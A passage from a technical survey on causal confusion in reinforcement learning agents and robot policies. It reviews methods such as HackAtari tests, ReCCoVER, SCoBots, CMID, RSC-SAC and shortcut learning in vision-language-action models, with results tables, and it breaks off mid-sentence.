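That is especially likely with colour changes. The PPO agents in the study see the game in greyscale, so a boxer that looks red to a person may just be a darker shape to the agent, perhaps harder to distinguish from its surroundings. The boxer's colour also never varied in training, so, like a wall that is always white, it wasn't a misleading cue. An agent that fails when the colour changes has learned a fragile way of recognising its own boxer, which is a serious weakness but a different one from using the opponent's paddle to locate the ball.

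The argument works better for the frozen Pong opponent, because the ball, the paddles and the background look just as they did in training and only the link between the ball and the opponent has changed. In the first HackAtari paper, Delfosse and colleagues also trained new PPO agents on this version. Agents trained on the original game scored 16.0 on it and −12.6 against the frozen opponent, while agents trained against the frozen opponent scored 18.1, so the changed game is no harder to learn. The agents trained on the original could still have failed because they had never seen the ball and the opponent so far apart, but this should mainly hurt an agent that uses the opponent's position.

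A more direct test would have the opponent's paddle keep following the ball, but always 20 pixels too high. An agent that relies on the opponent's paddle should then miss the ball by about 20 pixels in the same direction. If the unfamiliar image only disrupts the agent's play, there is no reason to expect misses in a consistent direction.

Other changes to how a game works are harder to interpret because they also change what earns points. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but fighting the monkeys earns 4.5 times as many points. Removing the monkeys takes away the agents' main source of reward. PPO agents trained from the start on this version also scored zero, because reaching the joey by trial and error is difficult. The original agents had learned what earned points, so their failure is better evidence of a misspecified reward than of causal confusion.

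In Freeway, an agent that has learned to wait until the car ahead has passed may wait forever behind a stopped one. Cars do determine when it is safe to cross, so this agent has found the right feature but learned too narrow a rule for using it. IMPALA and PPO also failed on different variations. IMPALA coped with cars that stopped in the road, but its score fell from 33 to 11 when they stopped at the edge of the screen. PPO's score fell to 8 when cars stopped in the road but rose from 31 to 39 when they stopped at the edge. Testing on a single variation can therefore misrepresent how well an agent adapts in general.

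Researchers still use HackAtari to test agents. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, trains agents on 13 Atari games, using five random seeds for each algorithm, and then tests them on altered versions. *JAXtari* (2026) offers Atari-style games that researchers can edit directly and run on the fast processors used for training. Easier editing should make it practical to compare several changes to the same object, such as hiding it, recolouring it and breaking its link with the ball.

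### Comparing the agent with others that can't see the feature

A lower score is easier to interpret if another agent, trained without the suspected feature, succeeds in the same situation. *ReCCoVER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) uses this comparison to check a policy before deployment.

1. The program finds critical states, where the agent's estimate of future return is higher than in any state it could reach in one step. These are often moments when the agent is about to complete part of its task.
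2. As in de Haan and colleagues' mask search, it trains a single network to work with different subsets of the features, but the network learns from reward instead of copying an expert.
3. It starts the simulator in a critical state and forces one feature to take a new value. It keeps only altered states that were rare in a recorded sample of the agent's play. With the threshold the researchers chose, that means states that occurred at most once.
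4. It runs the original policy and the masked policies from there for a few steps and compares their returns.

If the original policy fails and a masked policy does much better, the program reports causal confusion. If the original and masked policies all fail, the change may have made the task impossible, for example by moving the goal out of reach.

Gajcin and Dusparic tested this on a taxi that must pick up a passenger and drive to a destination on a five-by-five grid. They added a description of the passenger that predicted the destination. To produce a confused policy, they scrambled the destination feature during training, so the policy had to rely on the description. The program found 16 critical states and tried about nine changes in each. It reported confusion in four states, one for each possible destination, where the taxi was about to drop the passenger off. A policy that couldn't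 see the description did well in the same situations. The program reported no confusion at the pick-up points, where the destination doesn't yet matter.

In a second task, the agent drives behind another vehicle towards a traffic light. The confused policy had learned to copy the vehicle ahead. The program caught the error by making that vehicle run a red light, and the policy ran it too. A policy with no information about what the other vehicle was doing stopped correctly, but it wouldn't be safe on the whole route, because the agent sometimes needs that information to avoid a collision. The same feature can be useful in one situation and misleading in another, so Gajcin and Dusparic recommend a separate list of features for each part of the task. They retrained both policies this way, and the program found no further confusion.

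The procedure needs named features that it can hide and set separately, which camera images don't supply, and a simulator that can start from any chosen state. It will also miss a confusion if none of the masked policies does better than the original. Even five features have 32 possible subsets. The researchers tried only four subsets in the taxi task and three in the traffic task, which they could choose sensibly because they had planted the confusion themselves. A person also had to inspect the results to work out where each list of features should apply.

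### Reading the rule and removing the feature

SCoBots make the features visible from the start. Their name is short for Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents. A concept bottleneck is a stage of a model that passes on only quantities a person can understand, such as an object's position. A SCoBot has two of them:

image → objects and their properties → relations between objects → action

An object detector lists what is on the screen and where. A fixed set of functions then calculates relations such as distance and speed. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these numbers. A further step converts the network into a decision tree, a series of comparisons that a person can follow. In a skiing game, for example, the agent steers right because the horizontal distance to the left-hand flag is more than 15 pixels.

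In Pong, a saliency map could show only that the opponent's paddle mattered, whereas the tree showed that the agent used it in a comparison between the two paddles. After seeing this, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects, along with some inputs that Pong doesn't require, such as colours, and trained a new agent. The new agent scored 17.5 in the ordinary game, compared with 17.2 for the earlier SCoBot, and could still play when the opponent was invisible. It had learned to win with steeply angled shots that the opponent struggles to reach. This also strengthens the case against the original agents, because it shows that the ball and the agent's own paddle provide enough information to play well.

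Using named objects doesn't by itself prevent causal confusion, since the first SCoBot learned the same shortcut as the deep networks. A person has to read the tree, recognise the mistake and know that the feature is safe to remove. Deleting the opponent works in Pong, but deleting the vehicle ahead in the traffic task would remove information the agent needs. A person could instead delete only the relation that causes trouble, such as the vertical distance between the paddles, but the agent may recover the same information if the opponent's vertical position remains available in another form.

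The method also depends on the object detector. In the main experiments, the researchers used a tool that reads object positions almost perfectly from the console's memory, which isn't possible with a camera. To imitate a weaker detector, they made the tool miss objects 5 per cent of the time and added random errors of about 3 pixels to the positions. Agents that kept the neural network instead of the tree still learned comparable policies in every game except Kangaroo.

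The designer also has to choose suitable relations. Without them, the tree-based agents did worse in six of the nine games, because a decision tree can't easily calculate a distance from two separate positions. The existing list is incomplete. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, the agent needs to know how the corridors connect, which the positions of individual objects don't show.

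## Which training methods can break a correlation that runs through the training data?

An engineer who knows which feature misleads a policy can hide it, as Delfosse and colleagues did when they removed the opponent from their Pong agent's inputs. An experiment in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* suggests how much this can help. In the pole-balancing task CartPole, four numbers fully describe the cart and the pole. The researchers added eight numbers that pointed to the best action during training but were pure noise in the test. They trained one PPO agent on all 12 numbers and another, called CausalPPO, on only the original four. The maximum return is 500.

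| Version of the task | Four numbers: training / test | All 12 numbers: training / test |
|---|---|---|
| Standard pole | 500 / 500 | 416 / 15 |
| Pole twice as long | 487 / 487 | 460 / 23 |
| Pole three times as heavy | 346 / 347 | 490 / 14 |

CausalPPO's test score is only a rough ceiling for methods that must handle misleading features without being given a list of them. With the heavy pole, the agent that saw all 12 numbers reached 490 in training, so a good controller exists, but CausalPPO had not found it after 50,000 steps. An agent that used the hints while learning and then stopped relying on them might do better than one that never saw them.

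Two methods from 2023 try to break the correlation when no such list exists. Dunion and colleagues train the encoder to store correlated features in separate numbers, so that the policy can use one without the other. Ding and colleagues create artificial training examples in which the features no longer go together.

### When colour reveals which body the agent controls

Dunion and colleagues altered four image-based tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite: swinging up a pole on a cart, walking on two legs, spinning an object with a finger, and standing on one leg. Each task has two versions of the body, A and B, which differ in details such as the length of a part or the position of a joint. The two versions move differently, so each needs its own policy.

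Each episode uses body A or body B with equal probability. In training, A is blue in 95 per cent of its episodes and green in the rest, while B is green in 95 per cent and blue in the rest. Colour has no effect on how the body moves, but it predicts which body is in use in 95 per cent of training episodes. One test reverses the colour probabilities, and another makes both colours equally likely for both bodies.

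### Why forcing features to be independent fails

A common way to separate features is to penalise any statistical dependence between the numbers in the representation. Mutual information measures this dependence as the number of bits of information that one quantity provides about another, and it is zero only when the two are independent.

Suppose A has a long pole and B a short one, and the encoder already encodes the pole as the designer wants, with one number for its length and another for its colour. An observer who hasn't seen the colour lacks one bit of information about the length. Seeing the colour reduces this to 0.29 bits, so the two numbers share 0.71 bits. The penalty therefore counts against the correct representation throughout training. The encoder can lower the penalty by blurring one of the numbers or by merging both features into one, which is the mixing the designer wants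 to avoid.

Dunion and colleagues' method, CMID, penalises only the dependence that remains once two other things are known. For the nth number in the representation, the penalty is the conditional mutual information

I(zₜⁿ ; zₜ⁻ⁿ | zₜ₋₁ⁿ, aₜ₋₁)

where zₜⁿ is the number's current value, zₜ⁻ⁿ stands for all the other numbers, zₜ₋₁ⁿ is the number's previous value and aₜ₋₁ is the previous action. It measures how much the other numbers reveal about this one beyond what its own past and the last action already reveal.

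The pole's length stays the same throughout an episode, so once an observer knows the encoder's previous value for the length, the colour adds no information about it. The penalty therefore excludes the 0.71 shared bits and is zero for the correct representation.

The previous action matters because the policy chooses it using the whole representation, and it then affects several features at once. But knowing only the action would create a new dependence. If an agent pushes hard whenever the pole is long or falling, an observer who sees a hard push and a pole that isn't falling can infer that the pole is long. Also knowing the feature's own past removes this dependence. Guaranteeing independence requires the entire history of the feature and the actions, but Dunion and colleagues used only the latest step because agents trained with two or three steps took longer to perform well.

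### Swapping numbers between similar moments

A program can't easily calculate conditional mutual information for a representation with 56 numbers. CMID instead compares real representations with scrambled ones:

1. The encoder turns each frame in a batch of 128 into 56 numbers.
2. For the nth number, the program finds the five frames in the batch with the most similar previous value of that number and the most similar previous action.
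3. It builds a scrambled representation by keeping the nth number and taking the other 55 from one of those neighbours.
4. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell real representations from scrambled ones, while the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable.

The program repeats this for every number. In a frame with a long blue pole, for example, the nth number might represent length. The neighbours also had long poles a moment earlier, so about 95 per cent of them are blue. The scrambled representations therefore combine "long" with "green" about 5 per cent of the time, just as real ones do, and the discriminator detects no difference. If the program swapped numbers between randomly chosen frames, half the replacements would come from short poles. "Long" and "green" would then occur together half the time. The discriminator could easily detect this, so the encoder would have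 to represent one of the features less precisely to reduce the difference.

CMID penalises an encoder that stores the pole's angle in two places. The previous angle and push don't fully determine the current angle, because the pole's speed also matters. A neighbour's copy of the angle will therefore often differ from the original, and the discriminator can learn to detect the mismatch.

The condition is weaker for features that never change during an episode. A constant number's past value determines its present value, whatever it encodes, so a constant blend of length and colour would also satisfy the condition. The formula alone doesn't explain how CMID separates the length from the colour. One possible reason is that the encoder's numbers also respond to moving parts of the image and the neighbours are only approximate matches. Dunion and colleagues' saliency maps suggest that the separation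 happens. Some numbers responded mainly to the length of the pole with CMID, whereas individual numbers responded to many parts of the image without it.

Most visual agents receive several frames at once so that they can see movement. CMID encodes each frame separately, because speed directly changes position, which would keep the two dependent within a stack of frames. The policy then receives the last three representations together.

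### How much CMID helped

The researchers added CMID to SVEA, an algorithm that trains its value estimates on original and altered images. The table gives average returns after the correlation changed but before the agents could learn from the new conditions. The maximum return is about 1,000. TED is an earlier method that separates features by assuming they are independent, and CURL trains an encoder to recognise altered copies of the same image.

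| Task: reversed / uncorrelated colours | SVEA | SVEA with TED | CURL | DrQ | SVEA with CMID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole | 233 / 372 | 577 / 667 | 262 / 524 | 201 / 522 | 746 / 879 |
| Walking | 461 / 652 | 543 / 561 | 286 / 606 | 417 / 653 | 794 / 815 |
| Spinning an object | 634 / 680 | 755 / 821 | 386 / 562 | 843 / 872 | 940 / 953 |
| Standing on one leg | 686 / 527 | 624 / 643 | 306 / 343 | 532 / 532 | 826 / 816 |

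CMID raised SVEA's return by 77 per cent on average over these eight tests. The gains ranged from 20 per cent for standing with reversed colours to 220 per cent for the pole with reversed colours. Without the pole task, the average gain is about 43 per cent. The standing results are less certain than the rest because SVEA's five runs varied widely.

CMID also raised returns before the correlation changed, so part of the 77 per cent comes from better learning of the original task, which the correlation had made harder. In the pole task, SVEA didn't learn to control either body well and did worst with the rare combinations of body and colour.

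Other comparisons on the pole task support the choice of penalty. A version that penalised ordinary mutual information did worse than CMID both before and after the shift. So did a version that conditioned on the simulator's true features, and Dunion and colleagues attribute this to the extra networks it had to train. CMID also kept its advantage when the images were grey. Across 216 colours that the agents had never seen, the average return was 692 with CMID and 220 without it. CMID's main drawback is that it increased running time by 67 per cent on average.

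CMID generalised well until the correlation reached 0.99, where its score fell but stayed well above SVEA's. It keeps both the colour and the length in the representation, so the policy needs some exceptions to the correlation to learn which one to use. Like active sampling, CMID makes rare counterexamples more useful but can't create them if the training data has none.

### Planning for a change in the hidden cause

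Ding and colleagues consider what would happen if the common cause behind a correlation changed. In their state-confounded decision process, an unobserved confounder cₜ influences the next state. Each entry i of that state follows

sⁱₜ₊₁ ~ Pⁱ(· | sₜ, aₜ, cₜ)

and the confounder itself follows a distribution Pᶜ. In the traffic example, the confounder is the daily rhythm of human activity, which makes busy roads and daylight go together. The reward depends only on the state and the action. The hidden confounders that Li and colleagues study can also influence the recorded action and the reward, whereas this one only links parts of the state.

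The robust version looks for the policy with the best worst-case return:

max over π of min over P in U_σ(Pᶜ) of the expected return of π when the confounder follows P

U_σ(Pᶜ) is the set of all distributions within a distance σ of the training distribution Pᶜ. A larger σ prepares the policy for larger changes in the hidden cause.

Earlier robust methods instead allow for small, unstructured changes in the next state. This works poorly for spurious correlations. A busy road at night is far from anything in the training data, and an allowance large enough to include it also includes many impossible situations, which makes the policy too cautious.

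Ding and colleagues prove that the difference can be large, using an example in which only the first action matters. With the confounder at its usual value, action 0 leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and action 1 leads to none. If the confounder changes, these rewards are swapped. The earlier kind of robust policy always chooses action 0, however large its allowance. In an episode of 100 steps that begins with a reward of 1, it earns a total of 1 when the confounder changes. A policy that chooses by tossing a coin has an expected total of 50.5 whether or not the confounder changes. The coin toss spreads the risk without identifying which features are causal. The worst-case objective doesn't require the policy to identify them, so the practical algorithm has to deal with that separately.

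### One swap, worked by hand

A program can't change a confounder it doesn't observe. Ding and colleagues' algorithm, RSC-SAC, imitates the effect by altering recorded states. It picks one entry i of a state at random and replaces it with the value from another sample k, chosen to maximise

(sⁱ − sₖⁱ)² / Σ over j ≠ i of (sʲ − sₖʲ)²

This favours a sample that is very different in the chosen entry but similar in everything else.

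Suppose three numbers between 0 and 1 represent the brightness, the traffic density and the car's own speed in a driving scene. The current state is (0.9, 0.8, 0.5), a busy road by day. The program has selected brightness as the value to replace.

| Candidate | State | Squared difference in brightness | Squared difference in the rest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet road at night | (0.1, 0.1, 0.5) | 0.64 | 0.49 | 1.3 |
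| Busy road by day | (0.8, 0.8, 0.3) | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Busy road at dusk | (0.3, 0.7, 0.5) | 0.36 | 0.01 | 36 |

The program selects the dusk scene, so the new state is (0.3, 0.8, 0.5), a busy road in dim light. If the data contained no busy roads at dusk, it would select the night scene, and the new state would be (0.1, 0.8, 0.5), a busy road at night. The program can create a combination that never occurred in the recordings, which neither CMID nor active sampling can do.

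The altered state has no recorded outcome, so another network predicts the next state and the reward. This network contains a causal graph, a grid of 1s and 0s in which a 0 stops an input from influencing an output. Training fits the network to the recorded steps and penalises each 1 in the grid, so the network tends to drop inputs that do little to improve its predictions. If it drops the link from brightness to the reward, it will predict the same reward for a near miss at night as for one by day. The policy trains on a mix of recorded and altered steps, and can learn to slow down in heavy traffic whatever the light.

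Without the graph, the network could restore the correlation that the swap was meant to break. Darkness coincided with empty roads in the recordings, so a network that uses brightness might predict that the surrounding cars will soon be gone. Ding and colleagues saw a related problem in a task with coloured cubes. Swaps without a graph mixed the colours as intended, but the predicted paths kept the spatial pattern of the recorded ones only when the graph was used.

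### Eight tasks with a reversed correlation

Ding and colleagues' eight tasks run in CARLA and Robosuite, a simulator for robot arms. The first four tasks in the table link a relevant feature to an irrelevant one, and the last four link two relevant features.

| Task | Training | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Roads are busy by day and empty in the evening | Roads are empty by day and busy in the evening |
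| CarType | Trucks are slow and motorcycles are fast | Trucks are fast and motorcycles are slow |
| Lift | Green cubes are on the left and red cubes on the right | The colours change sides |
| Wipe | The slant of a dirty strip goes with the side on which a cube lies | Each slant goes with the opposite side |
| Behavior | Another car always accelerates | The other car always slows down |
| Crossing | Pedestrians cross when the traffic light is green | Pedestrians cross when it is red |
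| Stack | A cube and its target plate are on the same side of the table | They are on opposite sides |
| Door | The handle is low on a near door and high on a far one | The handle is high on a near door and low on a far one |

The next table gives returns in the shifted tests, scaled so that SAC scores 1.00 in training conditions. RMDP-G and RMDP-U add random noise to the states. ATLA trains against an adversary that alters what the agent observes, and MoCoDA recombines parts of recorded states. DBC is the method based on bisimulation, and "Active" is Gupta and colleagues' active sampling method.

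| Task | SAC | RMDP-G | RMDP-U | MoCoDA | ATLA | DBC | Active | RSC-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| CarType | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.77 | 1.03 |
| Lift | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.98 |
| Wipe | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Behavior | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 1.02 |
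| Crossing | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 1.04 |
| Stack | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.77 |
| Door | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.61 |

RSC-SAC averaged 0.91 over the eight tasks, compared with 0.40 for SAC and 0.38 for active sampling. It lost little performance in training conditions, where it scored between 0.92 and 1.06, but it learned more slowly than SAC. The lower scores on Stack and Door suggest that a correlation between two features can be harder to break when both matter.

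Active sampling learned the tasks, scoring at least 0.90 in training conditions. It probably failed under the shift because the data contained few or no exceptions to the correlation for it to emphasise. In Lift, for example, every green cube was on the left, whereas RSC-SAC creates its own exceptions. DBC barely learned any of the robot-arm tasks, scoring at most 0.31 on them even before the shift. The Behavior task tests misleading cues indirectly, because the shift changes how another car responds as well as which features go together.

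Every part of RSC-SAC contributed to its score on Behavior, which fell from 1.02 to 0.51 without the causal graph, to 0.41 without the network that predicts outcomes and to 0.66 without the swap rule. Penalising SAC's own input weights helped when the correlated feature was irrelevant but not when both features mattered. RSC-SAC worked well when it altered between 20 and 70 per cent of the samples, but altering more than 80 per cent lowered scores both before and after the shift.

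These agents received lists of 12 to 110 numbers, such as positions and speeds, rather than images, so the program could replace the brightness or a cube's colour by overwriting an entry. Swapping one pixel between two photographs would not have a comparable effect. Ding and colleagues suggest first using a generative model to separate the features in an image, but this has the same problem that limited de Haan and colleagues' mask search.

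### When a method would discard a causal feature

CMID assumes that each feature is independent of the others, given its own past and the agent's last action. Sudden events can violate this assumption. For example, when a pedestrian steps into the road, the car ahead may brake almost at once. Both matter to an agent driving behind, but the features' earlier values and the agent's last action don't predict the event, so the two features remain dependent. CMID then penalizes a correct representation, and the encoder may encode the pedestrian or the brake lights less accurately.

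*Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (2026) proves a similar result for methods that use a labelled attribute as the condition. An attribute such as an object's type can contain finer variations that the label doesn't record. If these correlate with another attribute, enforcing conditional independence can remove information that the representations need. CMID conditions on the past instead of labels, so the proof doesn't apply to it directly, but it can lose information in the same way whenever two causal features remain dependent after conditioning on the past.

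RSC-SAC assumes that a state is still meaningful after the program replaces one of its entries. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that replacing entries sometimes breaks real causal links and lowers performance. For instance, if a robot is holding a cube and the program replaces the cube's position, the new state has the gripper closed around nothing and the cube somewhere else.

A later experiment suggests that this can matter in practice. In *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2024), a simulated robot learns from recordings to lift one of four cubes. The cubes are always in a line in the recordings but scattered on the table in the test. Agents trained with Ding and colleagues' swap rule did poorly, which the researchers attribute to swaps that broke real cause-and-effect relationships. The 2024 paper's method, which accounts for what the robot's actions influence,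 reached a high success rate.

The sparse graph can also omit the wrong link. It can drop brightness because the exact positions of the cars predict a collision better than the time of day does. But if a cue predicted every outcome as well as the causal feature did, the penalty would not favor either one. The network might keep the cue instead of the causal feature, and the swaps would then train the policy to follow the cue.

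Enforcing the wrong independence condition can be worse than enforcing none. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) tests this by training classifiers to tell low handwritten digits from high ones when the digits are coloured. Colour matched the right answer in 90 per cent of one training set and 80 per cent of another, but in only 10 per cent of the test set. Ordinary training reached 27.2 per cent accuracy. A method that enforced a condition suited to a different causal structure did worse. Another used the right condition, but its penalty was too weak to stop the classifier from relying on colour. The best method chose the condition from the data and reached 45.2 per cent. Guessing would give about 50 per cent, so even this classifier relied partly on colour.

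### Newer methods that work from images

*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* cautions that learning an accurate causal model from raw pixels still takes a lot of computation and is statistically difficult. When the causal structure is hard to identify, it suggests that ordinary deep reinforcement learning with image augmentation may be more practical, though less robust. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 do try to separate features in images, but most of their tests change the appearance of a scene without reversing a cue that predicted reward.

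Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, divide each representation into content and style, and give the policy only the content. Their method, T2RD, works with an original image and a copy altered by random filters or an overlaid picture. Training requires three things:

- The content of both images must match.
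- The content of the copy and the style of the original must together reproduce the original's representation.
- The content of the copy and the agent's action must predict the content of the next original image.

T2RD performed best in the researchers' comparison when agents trained in one fixed scene faced new visual conditions. Like other methods that rely on image augmentation, it can discard a causal feature that the augmentation alters. A misleading cue such as a dashboard brake light could also survive the augmentation and count as content. The prediction step wouldn't remove it, because the driver's last action predicts exactly whether the light is on.

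*CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) starts from a large pretrained model that predicts video. It re-encodes each frame as four groups of numbers, according to whether the content responds to the agent's actions and whether it is relevant to reward. Only the two controllable groups receive the action as an input, and a reward predictor receives only the two reward-relevant groups. On a scale where random play scores 0 and an expert scores 1, planning with the new representation raised the average score from 0.175 to 0.199 on ten training tasks, and from 0.246 to 0.307 on six variants with a new background, object or maze.

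When only the background changed, most of the resulting change appeared outside the reward-relevant groups. This separation helps with distractors, but none of the variants reverses a cue that had predicted reward, and training would favour storing such a cue in a reward-relevant group. The network that predicts rewards during planning can also draw on all four groups, not just the reward-relevant ones.

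In imitation learning, *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) builds a causal graph into the policy and adjusts it during training. The image encoder produces 153,600 numbers, so the program can't try every graph, just as de Haan and colleagues couldn't train a separate policy for every mask. The method, Causal-ACT, generalised better than both the policy it extends and training on randomly varied scenes. But when the researchers let it use every input, it succeeded in only 2 per cent of attempts. They suspect this was partly because of irrelevant information and partly because the policy had had too little training with all its inputs visible. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) applies feature separation to large pretrained robot policies.

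*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) reverses a visual cue to test a learned reward rather than a policy. Its method, ReCouPLe, learns from comparisons between behaviours and the reasons for the preferences. In a simulated pushing task, the background colour correlated with the preferred behaviour during training, and the researchers swapped the colours for the test. A standard reward network then classified only 23.3 per cent of comparisons correctly, far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so it had learned to follow the background. ReCouPLe classified 79.3 per cent correctly, and 90.0 per cent in a version of the task with a wall.

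The reasons used by ReCouPLe contain information about what mattered that CMID and RSC-SAC don't receive, so someone has to supply them along with the preferences. Accuracy on comparisons also doesn't guarantee good behaviour, as Tien and colleagues found with their robots.

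## Do large pretrained robot policies still learn misleading cues?

They do in controlled tests. If a camera angle or background appeared with one task in training, the policy will often carry out that task when it sees the same view again, even if the instruction is for a different task. Most of these policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements.

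A vision-language-action model (VLA) is built on a vision-language model, called the backbone, which encodes the images and the instruction. Some VLAs predict movements with the backbone itself, while others add a second network, the action expert, which computes them from the backbone's representations. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) notes that most VLAs learn their movements by supervised fine-tuning, which is further training to reproduce recorded actions. This is behavioural cloning, so a misleading cue that helps predict the recorded actions can lower a VLA's training loss, just as it can a small network's.

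Training at scale might keep robot policies from learning misleading cues. The pretrained backbone has already learned what a spoon looks like in many settings, and the instruction names the task, so the policy doesn't need to infer it from the scene. The demonstrations also come from many laboratories with different cameras, tables and lighting. Open X-Embodiment, a widely used public collection, contains more than a million episodes.

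### Many laboratories, little overlap

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, used a simulator to test three policies trained on the Open X-Embodiment collection. They instructed the policies to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one part of the collection. All three consistently picked up a can of Coke instead, a task found only in another part.

The researchers trace this to how the collection is put together. They examined 27 of its component data sets, using pretrained networks to turn the first image of each episode into a vector. They then measured the diversity of each data set as

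1 / average of e^(−t‖u − v‖²)

where u and v are the vectors of two randomly chosen images and t sets how close two images must be to count as similar. The robot data sets scored far below ordinary image collections. Even DROID, a recent data set designed for variety, was less diverse by several orders of magnitude. The data sets also have little in common. Only 165 of the 182,158 tasks appear in more than one of them.

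A collection of data sets can therefore be varied as a whole while each task has its own setting. This can also happen within a single data set. In recordings from a Berkeley laboratory, the background changed as people moved around, and these changes coincided with switches between tasks.

Xing and colleagues calculate how strongly this ties the viewpoint to the task. Suppose two laboratories contribute equally, share no tasks or viewpoints, and each combine their own tasks and viewpoints independently. If u is the task and v the viewpoint, then

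2I(u; v) / (H(u) + H(v)) = 4 / (C + 4)

Here I is the information that task and viewpoint share, and H is the number of bits needed to specify each one. C is the number of bits needed to specify the task and the viewpoint within each laboratory, added up across laboratories. With one task and one viewpoint per laboratory, C is 0 and the ratio is 1, so the viewpoint determines the task. With four tasks and four viewpoints per laboratory, all equally common, C is 8 and the ratio falls to a third.

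However, variety within each laboratory doesn't remove the correlation. In both cases, the viewpoint still reveals which laboratory made the recording, and this gives one bit of information about the task. The ratio falls only because there is more left to specify. The laboratories have to share tasks and viewpoints to remove that one bit.

Sharing tasks and viewpoints isn't always enough either. Xing and colleagues give an upper limit on the ratio that falls to zero when both laboratories use all the same tasks and viewpoints, but this limit is wrong if they use them in different proportions. Suppose both laboratories have the same two cameras and two tasks. The first uses camera 1 for 90 per cent of its recordings and, independently, task 1 for 90 per cent, while the second uses each for 10 per cent. The formula gives zero, yet guessing the task from the camera would be right in 82 per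 cent of the combined recordings.

### What changing the data achieved

Xing and colleagues tested the explanation in LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. The robot had to put a bowl on a plate, and the instruction described where the bowl was. Each training set had two halves, each with its own bowl positions and range of camera angles. For the test, they swapped the camera angles between the two halves.

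They trained three policies, including π₀, a VLA that the company Physical Intelligence had pretrained on large robot data sets. When the angles in each half varied too little, or the two ranges were too far apart, the policies relied completely on the angle and never succeeded in the swapped test. Widening the ranges or bringing them closer together reduced this reliance in all three. The policies stopped following the cue before they began to succeed at the right task, so a policy can improve while its success rate is still zero.

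More variety can also make the problem worse. The researchers increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten by giving each task its own, so each viewpoint identified a single task. The success rate of MiniVLA, a small VLA, then fell to zero in the swapped test.

The researchers then fine-tuned π₀ on a real robot arm. They recorded 20 demonstrations of putting a tissue bag on a plate, all from the left camera, and 20 of doing the same with a snack bag, all from the right camera. Both bags were on the table every time. In the test they swapped the cameras. People watched each trial and scored it 1 if the robot clearly carried out the task paired with that camera in the demonstrations, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction.

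| Data for fine-tuning π₀ | Average cue-following score | Success with swapped cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 0.60 | 20% |
| With a third object, recorded from both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| With artificial images from the other camera's position | 0.15 | 55% |

The third object helped even though its demonstrations involved a different instruction, to put paper in a basket. They showed that the same camera could go with different instructions and the same instruction with different cameras, but they didn't teach the policy to pick up the tissue bag as seen from the right. If this works more widely, engineers may not need to record every combination of task and viewpoint. But each condition had only ten trials, and the researchers did not compare this with adding the same number of demonstrations from a single camera, so some of the gain may come from having more data.

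Xing and colleagues also cut objects out of the images and pasted them into the other scene, which made π₀ follow the scene less often. Like the artificial camera views, this requires the engineer to know which features are correlated. The researchers acknowledge that they did not identify which correlations policies trained on the whole of Open X-Embodiment rely on. Their experiments show how such a collection can lead policies to learn misleading cues, but not how often deployed robots fail as a result.

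### The same data with different backbones

The data are only part of the explanation. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata et al., 2026) repeated the viewpoint test with two tasks and a wider range of VLAs. SmolVLA, which is much smaller than π₀, never carried out the task associated with the viewpoint. Replacing its backbone with PaliGemma, which π₀ uses, made it the most susceptible of the SmolVLA variants. Qwen2.5-VL, a backbone with better average scores on vision-language benchmarks, also produced a policy that often followed the cue. Neither size nor general ability predicted which policies would resist the cue.

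Gerigk and colleagues propose a measure called the action margin, which can warn of the problem without any robot trials. The network first processes recorded images from tasks A and B with their correct instructions. Averaging the representations from which it computes its actions gives one reference point for each task. The network then processes images from task B with the instruction for task A. If h is the resulting representation, the margin is

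m = (‖h − c_A‖ − ‖h − c_B‖) / ‖c_A − c_B‖

where c_A and c_B are the reference points. The margin is −1 if h coincides with the reference point for the instructed task and +1 if it coincides with the one for the task that went with the image. Over 21 combinations of policy and viewpoint gap, its rank correlation with how often the robot followed the cue was 0.83, where 1 would mean exactly the same order.

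A developer could therefore compare backbones using only the training recordings. But the margin doesn't show which part of the image is misleading, because swapping whole images changes everything that looks different between the tasks at once.

The researchers also used the margin to find where the cue enters the network. One layer at a time, they blocked the action part of the network from using the image, the instruction or another input, and measured how the margin changed. In the early layers, the image shifted the representation towards the task associated with the viewpoint. In SmolVLA, the instruction shifted it back in later layers. In the policies that followed the cue, this second shift was weak or in the wrong direction. A policy can therefore encode a misleading cue and still act correctly if the instruction has enough influence in later layers.

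### Task scrubbing

Gerigk and colleagues' remedy, task scrubbing, makes the image a less convenient source of information about the task. During training, a small classifier tries to identify the task from the encoded image, and the visual part of the network learns to make it fail. The adversary that Wen and colleagues used against copied actions works in a similar way, but it tries to predict the previous action instead of the task. The training loss is

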